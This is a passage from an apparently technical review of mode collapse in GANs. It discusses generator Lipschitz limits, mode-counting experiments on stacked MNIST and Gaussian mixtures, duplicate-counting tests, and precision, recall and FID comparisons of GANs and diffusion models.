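Arora and colleagues also showed that the game can have an approximate equilibrium in such a state, where neither player can gain much by changing strategy. If each generator can produce something close to any single image, a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, again ignoring logarithms, can leave every discriminator of that size almost no better than guessing. The mixture can then be combined into one larger network with roughly $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters. They warned that ordinary training might not find this equilibrium.

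Gong, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Generated Distributions in GANs to Penalize Mode Collapse*, call the cause of mode collapse "currently inconclusive" and say that researchers usually blame the discriminator's poor judgement of diversity. They gave a discriminator batches of 128 real images, all from a single category of a stacked-digit dataset with 1,000 categories. Its average output was 0.78, where 1 means real, which they took as a sign that it ignored the lack of variety.

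Their result has another explanation. The generator produced only 24 of the 1,000 categories, so most of the test batches showed categories it never generated. An optimal discriminator would also call those images real. The trained discriminator's high output could mean that it had detected the missing modes, as in the opening example, but that the generator received no useful gradient.

### A continuous map has to cross the gap

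The opening example gave the generator two separate halves. A real generator is usually one continuous function of its noise, so nearby noise inputs produce nearby images. If some inputs give samples in A and others in B, some inputs between them must give samples in the gap. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep the generator has to be to keep those samples rare.

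The steepness is the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two noise inputs. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) notes that deep networks do have such a constant, although it can be large. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the data are a mixture of two round Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, and weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. An exact fit then requires

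$$L \;\ge\; \sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda))^2}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The second term in the exponent is zero for equal weights, which are the hardest case.

A one-dimensional example shows where the exponential comes from. Take equal peaks at $\pm5$ with standard deviation 1, and a generator whose output increases with the noise. To match the data, its slope at each input must equal the noise density there divided by the data density at the output. The input $z = 0$ maps to the middle of the gap, where the data density is $e^{-12.5}$ times the noise density at zero, so the slope there must be $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. For peaks at $\pm3$, it is only about 90.

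No practical generator is likely to fit the more widely separated pair of modes exactly, whatever divergence it minimises. This weakens both the claim that a better divergence would remove the problem and the assumption that a large network can represent every distribution. The result is a mild form of misspecification, in which the generator must either produce samples in the gap or miss a mode.

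We can estimate how often this should make the JSD favour dropping a mode. Salmona and colleagues' theorem also gives the smallest share of samples that must fall between two regions. For peaks at $\pm5$ and a generator that splits its remaining samples equally, the share between $-2$ and $2$ is at least:

| Steepest slope allowed | Share of samples in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
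| 10 | 16% |
| 3 | 50% |

The thick coin in the background section had a lower JSD than the always-heads coin unless it landed on its edge more than half the time. By the same calculation, dropping one of these peaks gives a lower JSD only if the generator's slope is limited to about 3. With a slope of 100, even reverse KL is only about 0.05 for a generator that covers both peaks, compared with 0.69 for one that drops a peak. A continuous generator can't fit the peaks perfectly, but if it is reasonably steep, dropping a large mode is not the best fit it can achieve.

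Salmona and colleagues' experiments show that training may not reach the best fit. They trained a GAN and a VAE on 50,000 samples from two equal Gaussians, using the same architecture for the GAN's generator and the VAE's decoder. With peaks at $\pm10$, the VAE covered both modes but put many samples between them. The GAN put few samples in the gap but lost parts of the data. Its generator became much steeper than the VAE's decoder, but both stayed far below the slope needed for an exact fit.

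They then controlled the slope of the GAN's generator directly. When spectral normalisation limited the slope to 1, the generator concentrated on one mode. (The limits that helped in the two-phase test were on the discriminator.) As the target slope increased from 5 to 15 to 25, the generator began to produce both modes but also became more prone to collapse. A steeper generator can represent the modes better, but it is harder to train.

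For image data, the size of this effect depends on how separate the modes are. Salmona and colleagues took one image of a three and one of a seven and made 10,000 noisy copies of each. Both the GAN and the VAE failed to reproduce them. All the models did better on the ordinary threes and sevens of MNIST, whose modes are less separated. The researchers suggested that GANs may do well on faces because face images do not form widely separated modes.

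In these experiments, a diffusion model, which turns noise into a sample through many small steps, avoided the gap even though its network stayed much less steep than the GAN's. Applying the network repeatedly can make the overall map steep even when each step is gentle. However, the diffusion model did not always get the proportions of the modes right.

Another way to avoid the limit is to choose at random among several generators, since each can then produce a different mode without crossing the gap. Arora and colleagues trained mixtures of five generators and five discriminators, although they did so because of the equilibrium result. On CIFAR-10, the mixture raised the Inception score of a DCGAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with about five times as many parameters reached 7.34. The same change raised a WGAN's score from 3.82 to 4.04. The mixture's gain over the larger single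 network suggests that extra capacity doesn't fully explain the improvement, but the Inception score doesn't show whether the mixture produced more modes.

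## Training experiments that count the modes

The number of modes in a set of real photographs is unknown, so it is hard to say how many a generator has missed. Researchers also train GANs on data with a known number of modes, change one part of the training and count the modes the generator produces. If missing modes return while the loss function stays the same, the divergence is unlikely to have been the main reason they were missing.

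### The standard tests

Three datasets became standard. The ring has eight round Gaussians in the plane, equally spaced on a circle, and the grid has 25 in five rows of five. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) used versions in which neighbouring peaks are about 77 standard deviations apart on the ring and 40 on the grid. Stacked MNIST places three randomly chosen MNIST digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 1,000 equally common digit combinations.

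For the ring and the grid, Lin and colleagues used the counting rule from *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017). They drew 2,500 samples and counted a peak as found if at least one sample fell within three standard deviations of its centre. For stacked MNIST, a separately trained classifier reads the digit in each channel of about 26,000 generated images, and a combination of digits counts as found if it appears at least once.

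The count reveals little about proportions, because a peak is counted if it receives even one sample. On the grid, a perfect generator puts about 100 of its 2,500 samples in each peak. If a generator gave one peak only a hundredth of that share, the peak would still be counted 63% of the time.

The count can also include combinations that the generator never draws, because the classifier misreads some digits. Suppose it misreads 1% of digits and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If the generator draws all the similar combinations at the normal rate, a missing one will appear in the count about half the time. The last few modes of a score near 1,000 are therefore not very informative.

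For this reason, researchers usually also report the reverse KL between the generated and true proportions of the modes. They use it only to measure the result, whatever loss the GAN was trained with. A generator that draws $k$ of the 1,000 combinations equally often scores $\log(1000/k)$, which is 6.9 for one combination and 0.105 for 900. With 26,000 samples, a perfect generator scores about 0.02 because of sampling noise.

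### The same kind of GAN can find 31 modes or 1,000

The count depends heavily on the size of the networks. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained small convolutional GANs on stacked MNIST. When the discriminator's three layers had 2, 4 and 8 filters, a standard GAN found an average of 31 of the 1,000 combinations. When they doubled the filters, the average rose to 628, with a standard error of 141. They also reported that "reasonably sized models" covered all 1,000 without special measures.

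These runs all used the same divergence. A discriminator with a few hundred parameters may be too small to detect which of 1,000 combinations are missing, as in the theory of small discriminators in the previous section. A low mode count for the original GAN is therefore evidence against the JSD only if a different loss does better with the same networks.

The training schedule matters too. In their main stacked-MNIST experiment, Lin and colleagues updated the generator twice for every discriminator update, the kind of imbalance Goodfellow and colleagues warned about in 2014. With this schedule, the standard DCGAN found only 79 combinations, although its discriminator had more than four million parameters.

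### Unrolled GANs

Metz and colleagues proposed letting the generator take account of how the discriminator will react. Before each generator step, the algorithm simulates $K$ further discriminator updates. Let $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ be the weights of the two networks, and let $\theta_D^K$ be the discriminator's weights after those updates. The generator lowers $V(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)$, whose gradient has two terms:

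$$\frac{dV}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}.$$

The first term treats the updated discriminator as fixed, and the second describes how the discriminator's updates would change if the generator changed. After the generator's step, the algorithm discards the simulated updates, and the real discriminator takes one ordinary step.

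An earlier coin example shows why this helps. The data were a fair coin, and a generator that produced heads three times in four moved to always tails when its discriminator stayed frozen. Against the frozen discriminator, $V$ is $-1.759$ for always tails and $-1.466$ for a fair coin, so always tails wrongly has the lower generator loss. If the discriminator reacts fully, $V$ is $-0.955$ for always tails and $-1.386$ for a fair coin, so the fair coin has the lower loss.

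As $K$ grows, the generator's objective approaches $V$ at the optimal discriminator. For the minimax loss, this is twice the JSD minus a constant, so unrolling brings training closer to minimising the JSD. If minimising the JSD caused the generator to lose modes, more unrolling should not bring them back.

On the ring of eight peaks, where Metz and colleagues used the minimax loss, unrolling did recover the missing peaks. Without it, the generator concentrated on one peak at a time and kept moving around the circle, so it had not settled at the minimum of any divergence. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight peaks and stayed there.

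Unrolling also helped on stacked MNIST. The table includes results from Lin and colleagues, who used the same networks but trained them five times as long. Their own method, packing, gives the discriminator several samples at once.

| Training | Modes found, smaller discriminator | Modes found, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN (Metz and colleagues) | 31 | 628 |
| 1 unrolling step | 65 | 524 |
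| 5 unrolling steps | 236 | 732 |
| 10 unrolling steps | 327 | 817 |
| Standard GAN (Lin and colleagues) | 79 | 488 |
| Packing, 2 samples | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, 3 samples | 601 | 867 |
| Packing, 4 samples | 667 | 820 |

Unrolling combines a better-trained discriminator with an extra gradient term. Metz and colleagues separated the two on the ring by switching the extra term off. Training became stable with three unrolling steps whether or not the term was included. They suspected that the discriminator was already close to its optimum, where the term vanishes. When they took five generator steps for every discriminator step, training needed five unrolling steps with the term and ten without it. Much of the benefit on this easy problem therefore came from having a discriminator closer to its optimum, and the extra term helped when the discriminator was further from it. The computation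 per training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps, $K$, so the comparisons do not hold computation fixed.

Metz and colleagues also tested a standard convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10, using zero, one, five or ten unrolling steps. For each image in a set of training images, they searched for the noise input that reproduced it best. Of the four versions, the one with ten steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the one without unrolling for fewer than 1%. Samples from all four looked equally good.

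### Showing the discriminator several samples

PacGAN's discriminator receives $m$ samples together, either all real or all generated, and returns one probability for the whole group. Grouping helps it detect missing modes, since four images of sixes in a row suggest that a generator draws only sixes, while a single image gives no hint of this. The generator and the form of the loss stay the same, and only the discriminator's input layer grows.

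With the non-saturating loss, Lin and colleagues found these averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Standard GAN | Packing, 2 samples | Packing, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (8 modes) | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Grid (25 modes) | 17.3 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Stacked MNIST (1,000 modes) | 79 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On stacked MNIST, reverse KL fell from 4.50 with the standard GAN to 0.06 when the discriminator judged samples in pairs. Both setups used the same generator architecture, so the standard GAN's generator could also have represented all 1,000 combinations.

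If we compare only the proportions of the combinations, a generator that draws 79 of them equally often has a JSD of 0.55 from the data and a softened reverse KL of 1.43. For the packed GAN, the values are about 0.015 and 0.03. The standard GAN's training therefore ended far from the best fit under either divergence, so reaching that fit does not explain why it lost more than 900 modes.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether packing helps only by enlarging the discriminator. On stacked MNIST, packing four samples increased the discriminator's parameter count by just 0.3%. On the grid, they varied the width of the discriminator's hidden layers from 50 to 250 units and saw no significant improvement, though the standard errors were large.

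However, packing does change the divergence. As *ComGAN* (2023) points out, a packed discriminator compares the joint distributions of several samples. The JSD between an always-heads coin and a fair coin is 0.216 for single tosses, 0.380 for pairs and 0.574 for groups of four, so the penalty for the missing mode increases. But the penalty for unrealistic samples increases by the same amount, since the thick coin that lands on its edge half the time has the same JSD from the fair coin as the always-heads coin does, for single tosses and for groups of any size. In this example, packing increases the JSD without making it more mode-covering.

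An optimal packed discriminator, which judges samples in groups, would also give zero gradient to a generator whose samples all lie in one of two equal, separate modes, because its output would be the same for every pair of points in that mode. Packing probably improves results on stacked MNIST so much because real networks learn to detect a lack of variety, which is easier to see in a group than in one sample.

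Lin and colleagues then applied packing to a WGAN with a gradient penalty, using smaller networks on stacked MNIST. The WGAN alone found 314 modes. Packing samples in pairs raised this to 928, and packing them in groups of four raised it to 966. The Wasserstein loss alone was not enough to keep the modes, and packing helped here as it had with the original type of loss.

Srivastava and colleagues give the generator a training signal that doesn't pass through the discriminator. A third network learns to map images back to noise, and training penalises the generator when this network cannot recover the noise behind a generated image. With this method, the generator covered 150 modes on stacked MNIST, compared with 99 for DCGAN. The gain is small, but it occurred even though the objective contains a mode-seeking divergence, the reverse KL, over pairs of images and noise inputs. The method introduced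 the extra network and the new objective together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### Changing the loss on a mixture of two Gaussians

*GAT-GMM* (Farnia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison that helps to separate the effect of the Wasserstein loss from the effect of limiting the discriminator's slope. The data were 640 samples from two equally common Gaussians in 20 dimensions, centred at $(1,\dots,1)$ and $(-1,\dots,-1)$, with a variance of 0.03 in every direction. A harder dataset had 100 dimensions and Gaussians stretched in random directions.

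All the neural GANs used four-layer networks, and the paper reports each method's best result over a grid of training settings. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a traditional algorithm for fitting mixtures. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Error, 20 dimensions | Error, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 0.338 | 35.4 |
| Original GAN, packing 3 samples | 0.324 | 36.1 |
| WGAN, clipped weights | 0.225 | 16.9 |
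| Spectrally normalised GAN | 0.027 | 6.11 |
| WGAN, gradient penalty | 0.023 | 6.08 |
| EM | 0.006 | 0.86 |

The spectrally normalised GAN almost matches the better WGAN, and the clipped WGAN is far behind both. The quality of the slope limit therefore seems to matter more than the loss. If the Wasserstein distance were the main reason for the improvement, the two WGANs should have similar errors and the spectrally normalised GAN should be close to the original GAN. The paper does not specify the loss of its spectrally normalised GAN, though the standard version keeps the original type of loss. The methods also differed in their optimisers and the learning rates tried, and the table has no error bars.

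To compute the error for each GAN, Farnia and colleagues split the generated samples by the signs of their coordinates, measured the mean and covariance of the positive and negative groups, and averaged the squared Wasserstein-2 distances from these to the true Gaussians. This error does not count modes. It also ignores how many samples are in each group, so a generator that put 99% of its samples in one mode could still get a perfect score.

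The error measures the position and spread of each mode. In 20 dimensions, a generator with the correct centres but a quarter of the correct standard deviation would score 0.338, the same as the original GAN. With four fifths of the correct standard deviation, it would score 0.024. The differences in the table could therefore come from lost variety within the modes, which may be why packing made so little difference. In 100 dimensions, a generator that returned only the two exact centres would score about 25, better than the original GAN.

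Farnia and colleagues saw mode collapse in the original GAN and the clipped WGAN at many training settings, but selecting the best setting hides how often it happened. Their method, derived from the Wasserstein-2 distance, matched expectation-maximization (EM). But it also used a discriminator designed for mixtures of two Gaussians and a generator that chooses at random between two Gaussians, so the distance alone does not explain its success. When they kept that generator but used ordinary neural discriminators, training was slower and less stable.

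### Learning where the exact JSD gives no gradient

Fedus and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the divergence from that of the training process. They started with the parallel lines from the WGAN paper, where the exact JSD is flat. The data lay on a line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator could produce any line. The discriminator was a small network with one hidden layer. They trained each type of GAN for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator steps before each, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

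The non-saturating GAN learned to match the data even when its line started parallel to the data's line without touching it. This contradicts the prediction that GANs cannot learn when the distributions do not overlap. The softened reverse KL, which Shannon and colleagues use to explain the gradient, cannot explain it in this case because that divergence is infinite for separate lines and has no slope either. The useful signal must have come from a discriminator that was not optimal. The section on the Wasserstein distance shows how this can happen, using a calculation for discriminators with a limited slope.

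Experiments with more discriminator training supported this explanation. With 100 discriminator steps per generator step, the non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse than with one, five or ten. Adding the WGAN's gradient penalty to its discriminator reduced the damage. The JSD account is therefore a poor guide when the discriminator is moderately trained, but it is partly right that a very well-trained one causes problems. The fit also became worse in higher dimensions when the learning rate stayed the same.

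This experiment tests the vanishing gradient, not missing modes, because the data have only one peak. A variant gave the generator more noise inputs than it needed. In individual runs of this variant from a poor starting point, the non-saturating GAN collapsed, while the same GAN with a gradient penalty trained stably.

For images, Fedus and colleagues used coloured MNIST digits, CelebA faces and CIFAR-10. They compared four methods, each at 27 settings:

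- the non-saturating GAN without a penalty;
- the same GAN with the WGAN's gradient penalty;
- the same GAN with the penalty from DRAGAN, an earlier method that limits the slope near the real data;
- a WGAN with its gradient penalty.

The experiments compare two losses with the same penalty, and two penalties with the same loss. Without a penalty, the non-saturating GAN sometimes collapsed severely. Either penalty made it more reliable and improved its best Inception scores, although each penalised version still collapsed on one dataset. A penalty derived from the Wasserstein distance therefore helps even without the Wasserstein loss.

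The loss may still matter. On faces, the non-saturating GANs usually had less variety than the real test images, and the WGAN came closer to the correct amount at more settings. But at other settings the WGAN produced images that did not look like faces, which raised its measured variety above that of the real data. The WGAN scored best with an independent Wasserstein critic on coloured digits and CIFAR-10, but that measure resembles the loss the WGAN was trained on. The WGAN also took five discriminator steps per generator step while the others took one, and its samples got worse when it took only one.

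### A paired loss with two penalties

Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the paired loss from the previous section in their 2025 model, R3GAN. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) had introduced losses of this kind, but computing limits restricted its experiments to certain losses and one random seed.

To stabilise the paired loss, Huang and colleagues added two penalties:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla D\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\|\nabla D\|^2.$$

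Here $D$ is the discriminator's score before conversion to a probability, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalties. $R_1$ acts on real samples and $R_2$ on generated ones. Both penalties pull the discriminator's slope towards 0, rather than towards 1 as the WGAN's penalty does, because a discriminator with a nonzero slope pushes the generator away from a perfect fit.

A small example shows the problem the two penalties solve. Suppose all the data is at 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\psi$. Near the solution, $\theta$ changes at the rate $-\psi/2$ and $\psi$ at the rate $\theta/2$, so the pair circles the solution without getting closer. Either penalty adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the rate for $\psi$, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the paired loss can fail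 to converge without a penalty and that, under certain assumptions, either penalty makes it converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

They then trained the same small networks on stacked MNIST with both losses:

| Loss | $R_1$ only | $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | training diverged | 693 modes, reverse KL 0.93 |
| Paired | training diverged | 1,000 modes, reverse KL 0.08 |

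The rows with both penalties differ only in the loss, so they are good evidence that the loss can affect how many modes a GAN finds. They also show that penalising the discriminator's slope is not always enough to find every mode. The modes the original GAN found were also uneven, since 693 equally common combinations would give a reverse KL of only 0.37.

The experiment can't show that how the JSD ranks imperfect fits caused the loss of modes. The paired loss changes both the divergence and the path that training follows, and Metz and colleagues had already found all 1,000 modes with standard GANs. The theorem about paired losses doesn't fully explain the result either, because the barrier between modes returns when training forms the pairs at random. The table also has no error bars.

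With a modern architecture, R3GAN again found all 1,000 modes, and its reverse KL fell to 0.029. Huang and colleagues compared this with published figures for other models, including 940 modes for StyleGAN2 and 959 for a WGAN with a gradient penalty. That comparison mixes many architectures. Lin and colleagues' small networks found only 314 modes with the same WGAN loss. Huang and colleagues also list PacGAN at 992 modes, although its own paper reports 1,000.

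### Variety lost within modes

A generator that memorised one picture for each of the 1,000 combinations would get a perfect mode count and a reverse KL of zero. Metz and colleagues addressed this by colouring MNIST digits from a continuous distribution and estimating the JSD between the real and generated colours. For their largest networks, the JSD fell from 0.034 without unrolling to 0.025 with ten steps, although a single step raised it to 0.050. Ten steps gave no clear improvement in the smallest networks.

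*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, from 2026, tests a remedy for this failure. An additional network is trained to identify which noise input in a batch produced each generated sample, and the generator is trained to make this easier. If all $B$ samples in a batch are identical, the network can do no better than chance and its loss is $\log B$. The loss falls when different inputs give distinguishable samples. Despite its name, this method is unrelated to the paired loss.

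The paper measures both coverage, the share of real samples with a generated sample nearby, and recall, the share of real data within the region that the generated samples reach. When the generated samples are thinly spread, recall can be high but coverage is low. The first two columns below are for a mixture of separate Gaussians, and the others are for data spread evenly around a continuous circle, which has no separate modes to drop.

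| Training | Recall, mixture | Coverage, mixture | Recall, circle | Coverage, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| With $R_1$ | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| With pairing | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| With both | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On the circle, the generator reached nearly everywhere with the gradient penalty, but its samples were bunched together, and pairing spread them out. On the mixture, pairing alone left one Gaussian uncovered, and only pairing combined with the penalty worked well. The paper says that $R_1$ alone "avoids mode dropping" on the mixture, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.27. Its plots of two toy distributions also show samples bunching under R3GAN's loss, so a loss that recovers every mode may still lose variety within them.

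A mode-seeking divergence probably didn't cause this failure. Suppose the data have two equal, well-separated Gaussian peaks in one dimension. Reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, is 0.69 for a generator that copies one peak and drops the other, but 0.92 for a generator that covers both peaks at a quarter of the correct width. It therefore penalises the lost variety within each peak more than the loss of a whole peak.

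On CIFAR-10, pairing raised StyleGAN2's average coverage over three seeds from 0.64 to 0.73, while average recall stayed at 0.42. With data augmentation, which randomly alters the images given to the discriminator, coverage was 0.78 with or without pairing. The augmented runs also used a weaker gradient penalty and about three times as many training images, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, but StyleGAN2's coverage improved without any change to its adversarial loss.

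## Diversity measured in large image generators

When the modes are unknown, as in a collection of face or bedroom photographs, researchers look for repeated images, check which objects are missing, or measure how much of the real data lies close to generated samples.

### Counting duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many distinct images a generator can produce. Their method uses the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator produces $N$ images equally often, a batch of $s$ samples contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. For large batches,

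$$P(\text{no duplicate}) \approx e^{-s^2/(2N)}.$$

A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks them for near-duplicates. The researchers then look for the batch size at which about half the batches contain a duplicate.

For a DCGAN trained on CelebA faces, a batch of about 400 images had even odds of containing a duplicate. A batch of 400 has 79,800 pairs, so $N$ is about $79{,}800/0.693$, or 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate $s^2$, which gives 160,000. Both numbers are below the 200,000 photographs in the training set. With batches of 640, they found duplicates 90% of the time, close to the 83% expected for $N = 115{,}000$.

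They also tested a GAN that generates CIFAR-10 images of a requested class, using one model and one loss for all classes. A batch had even odds of containing duplicates at 500 images for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but at only 50 for cars and frogs. By the same arithmetic, the GAN could produce about 180,000 distinct aeroplanes but fewer than 2,000 distinct cars. The dataset has 6,000 images of each. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the GAN had not simply memorised its data.

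Arora and Zhang also widened the discriminator while keeping the loss and other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This is what the theory of finite discriminators suggests, though they called the experiment a crude first test.

The birthday test detects missing modes poorly. If a generator lost half of its equally common modes, $N$ would halve, but the batch size that gives a 50% chance of a duplicate would fall only from 400 to 283. The test can also greatly underestimate $N$ when one image is very common. A generator that returns the same picture 10% of the time will repeat it in 61% of batches of 20, however varied the rest of its output is. Arora and Zhang had this problem with bedroom images, where 43 of 900 samples had the same noise pattern. They couldn't run the test on VAEs because the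 faces were too blurry to judge, so their results don't compare GANs with models trained on approximate maximum likelihood.

### Precision, recall and FID

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that one number cannot distinguish between different failures, and proposed measuring quality and variety separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the version that became standard. In it, precision is the probability that a generated image falls within the support of the real data, and recall is the probability that a real image falls within the support of the generator. A generator that drops some modes but reproduces the others perfectly has a precision of 1 but a recall below 1.

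To estimate the generator's support, the method converts each image into a list of features with a trained network. It then draws a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach the third-nearest other generated image. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball.

Because recall depends on the support, it barely reflects proportions. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator produces heads 99% of the time. With enough samples, its recall is 1, but its JSD is 0.193, almost as high as the 0.216 of a generator that always produces heads. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, noted that most later versions of the metric report only the extreme values of precision and recall. They recovered whole curves, which give a fuller comparison.

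Most papers still rank generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. It fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_{\text{data}}-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{data}}+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_{\text{data}}\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the features. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 scores 0.25. So does a generator with the right mean but half the spread. The first produces images that are slightly wrong and the second has lost variety, but their scores are equal.

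### Objects missing from scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for specific things that generators leave out. They used a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes to compare 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. They summarised the differences by applying the FID formula to the area that each object class covers.

| Generator of bedrooms | Distance from real object statistics |
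|---|---|
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |

The WGAN produced too few beds, curtains and cushions despite its Wasserstein loss. StyleGAN matched the real amounts of these but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN also trains with a gradient-penalised Wasserstein loss, so the fivefold improvement between the first two rows came from other changes, such as its architecture and its training on gradually larger images.

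Bau and colleagues then took individual photographs and searched for the closest reconstruction of each that the later layers of Progressive GAN could produce. The full generator cannot produce anything that those layers cannot. The reconstructions omitted large human figures entirely rather than rendering them badly. The same search reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so the omissions probably reflect a limit of the generator rather than a failed search.

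These results suggest that Progressive GAN's generator is misspecified. If it can't draw people well, it must either draw them badly or omit them, and a mode-seeking divergence favours omission. But Progressive GAN was not trained to minimise the JSD, so the omissions are not evidence against the JSD in particular.

### Seven losses with equal tuning

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven GAN losses using nearly the same networks. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 combinations of training settings drawn at random from wide ranges, then trained with the best combination 50 more times from different starting weights. Besides the losses already described, they included BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), and a VAE for comparison. The table gives the mean FID.

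| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares GAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
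| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN. A supposedly worse loss could outperform a better one if it had a much larger tuning budget.

Their own table qualifies this conclusion. The clipped WGAN has a lower mean FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST is negligible. On CelebA, the gradient-penalised WGAN scores 25 points lower than the non-saturating GAN, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. But the WGAN's advantage depended on tuning. In a second experiment, the researchers tried 50 settings for each model, drawn from narrower ranges they had chosen using Fashion-MNIST. Those ranges worked well on other datasets for the non-saturating GAN, but less well for the WGAN.

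The comparison between the minimax and non-saturating losses is more informative about the JSD. The non-saturating loss had the lower FID on every dataset, although we might expect it to lose more variety because its ideal form minimises the softened reverse KL, which is more mode-seeking than the JSD. Either the way these divergences rank imperfect fits caused little loss of variety in these GANs, or other advantages of the non-saturating loss, such as stronger gradients, outweighed the lost variety.

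FID doesn't separate missing modes from poor image quality. Lucic and colleagues confirmed that it rises sharply when whole classes are missing from a sample, but it also rises when images are blurry. The VAE has the worst FID on every dataset, although *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* found VAEs less prone to mode collapse than GANs. The averages in the table also exclude outlying runs, which were usually severe mode collapses or training failures, so they omit some of the runs most relevant to missing modes.

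To measure recall directly, Lucic and colleagues trained the models on images of triangles. For each test triangle, they searched for the noise input that reproduced it best, and they defined recall as the share of test triangles that the generator could reproduce closely. Both the non-saturating GAN and the WGAN did well when the researchers chose training settings by a combined precision and recall score. Triangles vary continuously and don't form separate modes, so the experiment tests variety in general rather than mode dropping.

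A model can also do well on a divergence it was not trained to minimise. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) describes work by Im and colleagues, who measured the distance between real and generated images with classifiers trained on several divergences. WGANs had the smallest distance even on measures that their training had not used.

### GANs and diffusion models on ImageNet

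Recent papers usually compare image generators on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives recall at 256 by 256 pixels from two sources. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists figures for several models, and Lin, Shi and colleagues remeasured the GANs from their released weights in *SubFlow* (2026).

| Model | Type | *Generative Modeling via Drifting* | *SubFlow* |
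|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (deep version in the first column) | GAN | 0.28 | 0.277 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.53 | 0.487 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | – | 0.484 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 0.57 | – |
| SiT | Flow, closely related to diffusion | 0.59 | – |
| MeanFlow | One step, trained by regression | – | 0.435 |

In *SubFlow*, the diffusion models had recalls between 0.52 and 0.65. GANs therefore still cover less of the data, but the gap is much smaller for StyleGAN-XL than for BigGAN. Since these two GANs differ so much, being a GAN cannot by itself explain BigGAN's low recall.

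Part of BigGAN's low recall may come from how people sample from it. Its users often apply the truncation trick, which avoids extreme noise inputs to make images more realistic but less varied. Diffusion models have a similar control, called guidance, which pushes samples to match the requested class or prompt more closely. Either control can change recall without changing the training loss. BigGAN was also trained with the hinge loss, so its recall doesn't measure the effect of minimising the JSD.

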